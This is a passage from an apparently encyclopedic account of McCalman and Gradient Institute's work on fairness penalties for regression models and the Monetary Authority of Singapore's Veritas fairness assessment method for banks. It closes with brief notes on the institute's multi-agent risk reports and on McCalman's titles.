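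Least squares can produce negative probability estimates, so the software passes the estimates through a smooth function that makes them positive and then rescales them to add up to one. McCalman had tried a similar fix for negative weights in his thesis.

### Experiments with crime and law school data

Steinberg and colleagues tested the penalty with linear models on two American datasets. The first combines census information with violent crimes reported in 1,994 communities, and they treated communities where more than half the residents identified as Black as the protected group. The second covers more than 20,000 law students. They used a random sample of 5,000 to predict students' grades, with race as the sensitive attribute.

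They compared their method with two penalties that Berk and colleagues had published in 2017, changing only the penalty in the model. They also measured fairness with slower estimators of mutual information, separate from the one used in training, so that the evaluation would not favour their method.

On the crime data, the quadratic version gave the best trade-off, losing the least accuracy for a given gain in independence or separation. One of Berk and colleagues' penalties came close at some settings but could not fully satisfy either criterion, and at high weights it moved away from separation again. This is unsurprising because the penalty targets differences in average predictions, not in the whole distribution. The linear version did badly because its classifier was too simple to detect how much the predictions revealed about race, so it penalised the wrong thing. On the law school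 data, the linear version was mostly good enough.

Ordinary models with no fairness penalty already satisfied sufficiency on both datasets, so the experiments did not really test it, and the team left those results out. They had described the paper as the first investigation of the trade-off between accuracy and all three criteria in regression, but its evidence from real data covers only two.

The gain in speed is clearer. As the sample of law school data grew, training time rose with the square of the number of students under Berk and colleagues' penalties, but only in direct proportion under the new penalty. Training on 20,000 students instead of 5,000 would therefore take about 16 times as long with the older penalties and about 4 times as long with the new one. The least-squares classifier was also much faster than logistic regression when used inside the same penalty, and the resulting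 models were equally good.

The team tested the fast estimate's accuracy on 100 simulated scenarios in which they could calculate the true mutual information. The groups differed in their typical outcomes, their typical predictions or how accurate the predictions were. The fast estimate was reasonable, but the estimators that needed the most computation were more accurate. In the paper's conclusion, the team describes the approximation more favourably, as "not significantly less accurate". Outcomes and predictions followed a Gaussian distribution within each group in all 100 scenarios, so the test doesn't show how well the estimate works on less regular data.

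### Choosing between the criteria

A fast penalty is useful only once someone has decided which criterion to enforce, and in most real problems no model can satisfy all three. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove this for yes-or-no outcomes in *The Pokémon Theorem*. If the outcome is more common in one group than the other, no score with any predictive value can satisfy even two of the criteria unless it predicts perfectly.

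Independence and sufficiency conflict when groups have different default rates. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of the other default on their loans. Under sufficiency, people with the same score default at the same rate in both groups. Under independence, both groups have the same distribution of scores. If both conditions held, the groups' overall default rates would be equal rather than 30% and 10%.

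The same thing happens in regression. In an earlier paper from the institute, *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) trained a model on the crime data with one of Berk and colleagues' penalties. With little weight on the penalty, the model came close to satisfying sufficiency, but it predicted more crime in Black communities than in others with the same recorded crime rate. Raising the weight reduced that difference but increased the overall error, and the model no longer satisfied sufficiency.

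McCalman and his co-authors never claimed that the mathematics could choose. Their algorithm takes the criterion as an input. In Gradient Institute's *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019), which all six wrote with Simpson-Young and Linda Przhedetsky, they say that a designer "has to make a conscious choice" among definitions of fairness, knowing that another choice could lead to a very different outcome. Where nobody can express a reasonable ethical aim in mathematical form, they write, AI may be the wrong tool. McCalman had told Data61 much the same, calling the correct notion of fairness an ethical question and not a technical one. He added that people are bad at putting numbers on trade-offs, which is a difficulty for anyone who has to set γ. People asked the institute about this often enough that he wrote a post on who should decide, *Whose ethics?*

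This answers the criticism that the method hides a moral choice in a formula, but it gives a designer little help in making that choice. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, go further and argue for separation. A perfectly accurate model always satisfies separation but violates independence whenever the groups' outcomes differ. They also extend the institute's measure to continuous sensitive attributes such as age, which the original could handle only when split into bands.

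Their argument depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate and fair, and they leave that judgement to experts in each field. The institute's white paper describes a case where the record was misleading. An American health programme chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, probably because poorer access to care had kept their spending down. A model that predicted cost perfectly would satisfy separation with cost as the outcome, but would still pass over sicker people. The otherwise good case for separation is therefore much weaker when the outcome is a stand-in for what the designer cares about.

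Other recent work extends the tools and leaves the user to choose a definition of fairness before training. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) applies a mutual information penalty to classification with several sensitive attributes at once, such as race and sex.

Matsui Smola and Smola doubt that any list of criteria could be long enough to ensure fairness. They represent each group's data as an average of kernels, the same device McCalman used in his thesis, and treat each criterion as a check for differences in one direction. A finite list covers only finitely many directions, so if the groups' data differ at all, some further criterion will fail. This notion of unfairness is very broad, since many differences between groups have no bearing on any decision. More practically, they also show that approximate fairness is still possible, but that it reduces predictive power, and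 does so more when the groups' outcomes differ more. A designer using the institute's penalty faces the same kind of trade-off when setting γ.

Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, find that independence and separation can both hold when there are more than two possible outcomes, but only under very specific conditions. Otherwise, they regard choosing between the two as unavoidable and say the choice depends on the problem. For instance, a doctor has no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for men and women if a disease is more common in one sex. From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require providers of many high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but as Grazioso and colleagues point out, it does not specify how to measure that bias. This leaves the choice of measure to providers,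 technical standards and ultimately the interpretation of discrimination law.

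## Fairness assessment in finance, later roles and present work

A designer using the fair regression penalty still had to choose which criterion to enforce and how much accuracy to give up for it. McCalman spent 2020 working with a larger group on how a bank should make such choices. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, had started the project. According to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness*, MAS wanted to know what a bank should do in practice if society demands that its use of AI be fair.

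*Assessing AI Fairness in Finance* (McCalman et al., 2022) is a four-page article in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering society IEEE. McCalman and Steinberg wrote it with Grace Abuhamad, Marc-Etienne Brunet, Robert C. Williamson and Richard Zemel. The group came from Gradient Institute, the software company ServiceNow, the Vector Institute in Canada and the University of Tübingen. The article sets out the reasoning behind an assessment method they had helped to develop for MAS. McCalman (2021) had already explained the method in an essay for Gradient Institute, also titled *Assessing AI fairness in finance*.

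### From principles to questions

MAS had published its FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) in 2018. Four of them concern fairness, and McCalman objected that a bank could not act on them directly. One forbids decisions that systematically disadvantage people without justification, but MAS did not define systematic disadvantage or choose a way to measure it. Researchers had produced many fairness measures, but there was little advice on which one suits a given loan or credit card system.

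The Monetary Authority of Singapore convened Veritas, a consortium of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms. A smaller core group wrote the fairness method. According to Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics for bank AI*, the bank UOB and the AI firm Element AI worked on fairness measures for credit scoring, while HSBC, Gradient Institute and IAG's Firemark Labs worked on those for customer marketing.

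Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance* names McCalman and Steinberg among the people who developed the method. The two presented it with Element AI colleagues on 4 March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. McCalman was also first author of the 2022 article. He was clearly a main contributor, but these credits don't show who led the project.

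The method has five parts, according to webinar slides from Télécom Paris (2021). Part A is preparatory, and the other four match the four fairness principles.

| Part | What the bank has to do | Principle behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Describe the system's objectives and context | None directly |
| B | Examine data and models for unintended bias | Review data and models regularly for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias |
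| C | Measure disadvantage | Do not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups without justification |
| D | Justify the use of personal attributes | Use personal attributes as inputs only where there is a justification |
| E | Examine how the bank monitors the system | Review decisions regularly to check that models behave as intended |

The bank starts by defining the scope of the assessment and adapting it to the system. Its staff then gather information, decide on measures and complete the analysis, before responding to feedback and reporting the results. In practice they work through 18 questions, each with guidance. The people who design, build and run the system write the answers, and an independent assessor uses them to judge how well the system meets the principles. A bank can also use the questions while it is still designing a system.

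### Letting the bank say what is fair

The method requires the bank to state its fairness objectives and how it will measure them, preferably before anyone builds the system. The bank then has to produce evidence that the system meets those objectives. The method does not prescribe a definition of fairness.

McCalman's argument for this starts from the philosophical view that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people who understand it well still disagree about what it requires. In his hiring example, one employer sets gender quotas to offset past and present discrimination, and another hides applicants' gender from the people choosing. Both can give reasons for calling their process fair, but they will hire different people. Choosing a mathematical measure of fairness for an AI system means taking a side in a dispute like this, so McCalman thought nobody could sensibly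 choose one measure for a whole industry. No jurisdiction had yet required particular measures in particular circumstances, and he doubted that any could or should. The choice therefore fell to the people responsible for each system.

Under this approach, an expert can establish from the evidence whether a system meets its stated objectives, but it is an ethical question whether those objectives are fair. McCalman wanted affected customers, ethics panels, regulators and the public to be able to challenge the bank's answer to that ethical question.

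A bank might make a fairness claim that it can easily meet. The assessor offers some protection, since the final judgement concerns the MAS principles as well as the bank's own targets. But those principles are vague on the points the bank has filled in, so outside scrutiny of the claim matters a great deal. McCalman acknowledges that a full assessment discloses a system's objectives, performance and customer profiles, which banks regard as highly sensitive. He hoped that they would publish some or all of their assessments anyway, but the method gives them no strong reason to.

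### Starting from harms and benefits

A bank needs guidance to choose its own measures, so the method has it first identify the people the system affects, list the harms and benefits to each group, and estimate how these are distributed. The bank then chooses measures based on that list. If the most important harm is refusing loans to people who would have repaid them, the bank should compare the share of such applicants it refuses in each group. Equal shares would satisfy half of the separation criterion from the fair regression work (the other half concerns people who would have defaulted), but here the bank chooses the measure because it reflects a harm it can explain to a customer.

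Gradient Institute's part of the project, customer marketing, shows why this helps. An advertisement does not refuse anyone a product, so the usual comparisons of approvals and errors miss most of what can go wrong. McCalman and his colleagues adopted the principle that if marketing causes someone to acquire a product they would not otherwise have had, the marketing system is partly responsible for the product's effects on them. On this view, anyone assessing a system that encourages smoking has to consider the effects of tobacco.

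Their case study was a synthetic system for marketing personal loans. The team measured, among other things, how far marketing raised the default rate above that of "walk-in" customers, who had come to the bank by themselves, first for everyone and then for groups at particular risk. A system could reach every group equally often and still do badly on this measure if people who were already struggling defaulted more often on the extra loans.

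The comparison with walk-in customers is only a rough guide to what the marketing caused, because people who walk in may differ from those who answer an advertisement in income, urgency or experience with debt. A bank could estimate the effect more accurately by withholding the advertisement from a random group. Suppose it advertises to 10,000 people, of whom 300 borrow and 18 default, while among 10,000 similar people who don't see the advertisement, 100 borrow and 4 default. The advertisement produced 200 extra loans and 14 extra defaults, so the default rate on the lending it caused was 7%, compared with 6% among all borrowers who saw it and 4% among those who didn't. Under the responsibility principle, the bank would need the 7% figure, calculated separately for each group at risk.

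McCalman acknowledges that most standard fairness measures count harms as though each were equally bad, even though a cancelled credit card is a nuisance to a wealthy customer and can be devastating to someone short of money. Systems also produce several harms and benefits at once, and he calls the ethical trade-off between them an unsolved problem. He adds that concepts such as wellbeing and mental anguish cannot really be expressed in mathematics.

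These admissions fit poorly with the opening of the same essay, where he repeats his 2017 argument that AI systems can be expected to meet ethical standards only if designers encode those standards mathematically. The argument holds up reasonably well for the systems he had in mind, which score and rank customers by optimising a number. It is too strong for AI in general now that developers can give a language model ethical instructions in ordinary words, although the model may not follow them reliably. The method is also more flexible than the argument suggests, because it leaves the final judgement to a human assessor who reads written answers as well as measurements.

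### Which systems get a full assessment

A large bank may run hundreds of models, many of them small or experimental, and assessing each one fully could be too much work. The method scales the effort to the risk. McCalman suggests sorting systems by their internal complexity, their autonomy, the impact of their mistakes and the number of people they affect. A model that only informs future research might be exempt, while the riskiest would be assessed on every question. Banks already grade models this way for financial risk, so the fairness questions can be added to a process their staff know.

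This is sensible, and probably necessary if anyone is to use the method, but it makes the first sorting very important. A bank has to estimate a model's impact before doing the analysis meant to reveal it, and McCalman warns that impacts can be indirect and hard to measure. A busy risk team might, for example, approve a marketing model without that analysis.

### Use after 2021

The assessments were voluntary. The Singapore law firm CNPLaw noted in *Fairness Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics* (March 2021) that the method created no regulatory obligations and it remained to be seen how the principles would fare "beyond simulated studies". Gradient Institute, however, reported that the developers had applied the method to live systems in two large banks.

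Both accounts can be right, because the team published case studies built on synthetic and open data to protect confidential information, while banks in the group assessed similar systems internally. HSBC (2021) announced in January that it had "successfully concluded" the marketing work. But outsiders cannot tell from the synthetic cases whether an assessment ever led a bank to change a system, which would be the best evidence that the method works.

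There is better evidence that the Singapore project lasted. The consortium released open-source software for the fairness assessment in February 2022, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* describes a second version with an improved fairness method and new assessments for ethics, accountability and transparency. By then the consortium had 31 members. The Financial Markets Authority, New Zealand's financial regulator, cites the 2022 article in *Understanding Fairness*, a paper on its website.

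### Multi-agent systems

Gradient Institute has since studied systems in which several AI agents, each built on a large language model, work together. In its 2025 report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O’Callaghan, Liam Carroll and Tiberio Caetano analysed failures that arise when agents interact, including communication breakdowns that spread from one agent to the next and shared blind spots. Caetano summed up the problem for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

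The department funded a follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which added Dustin Venini as an author. McCalman is not an author of either report, and the acknowledgements in the first do not mention him, so the arguments belong to his former colleagues. No statement by him about language model agents has been found. The closest is his advice that banks should give more scrutiny to systems with more autonomy. That advice concerned one system at a time, and the 2025 report gives a reason to think this would not be enough for agents, because a group could fail even if each agent in it passed its own assessment.

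### Titles and present work

McCalman's title in early 2021 was Chief Practitioner. He signed his February essay with it, and it also appears in the institute's notice of the March tutorial and in an undated biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. In May 2026, the institute's people page listed him as its former CTO. The public record does not show when he started or left that job. He may have become CTO after his time as Chief Practitioner, since organisations usually describe former officers by their last post, but this is only an inference.

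Some descriptions of McCalman call him the institute's chief scientist, but Gradient Institute still lists Caetano in that post.

It is also unclear whether McCalman keeps a formal connection with the institute, and no reliable public source gives his present post. Gradient Institute's *Our Team* lists him after the current staff, among names that include university professors, managers from Telstra and IAG, board members and his co-author Abuhamad. An adviser or fellow might well appear there, but his entry gives no current role. His latest publication in a bibliographic database is the 2022 finance article, but the database omits the 2014 geophysics paper, so a gap after 2022 does not show that he stopped publishing.
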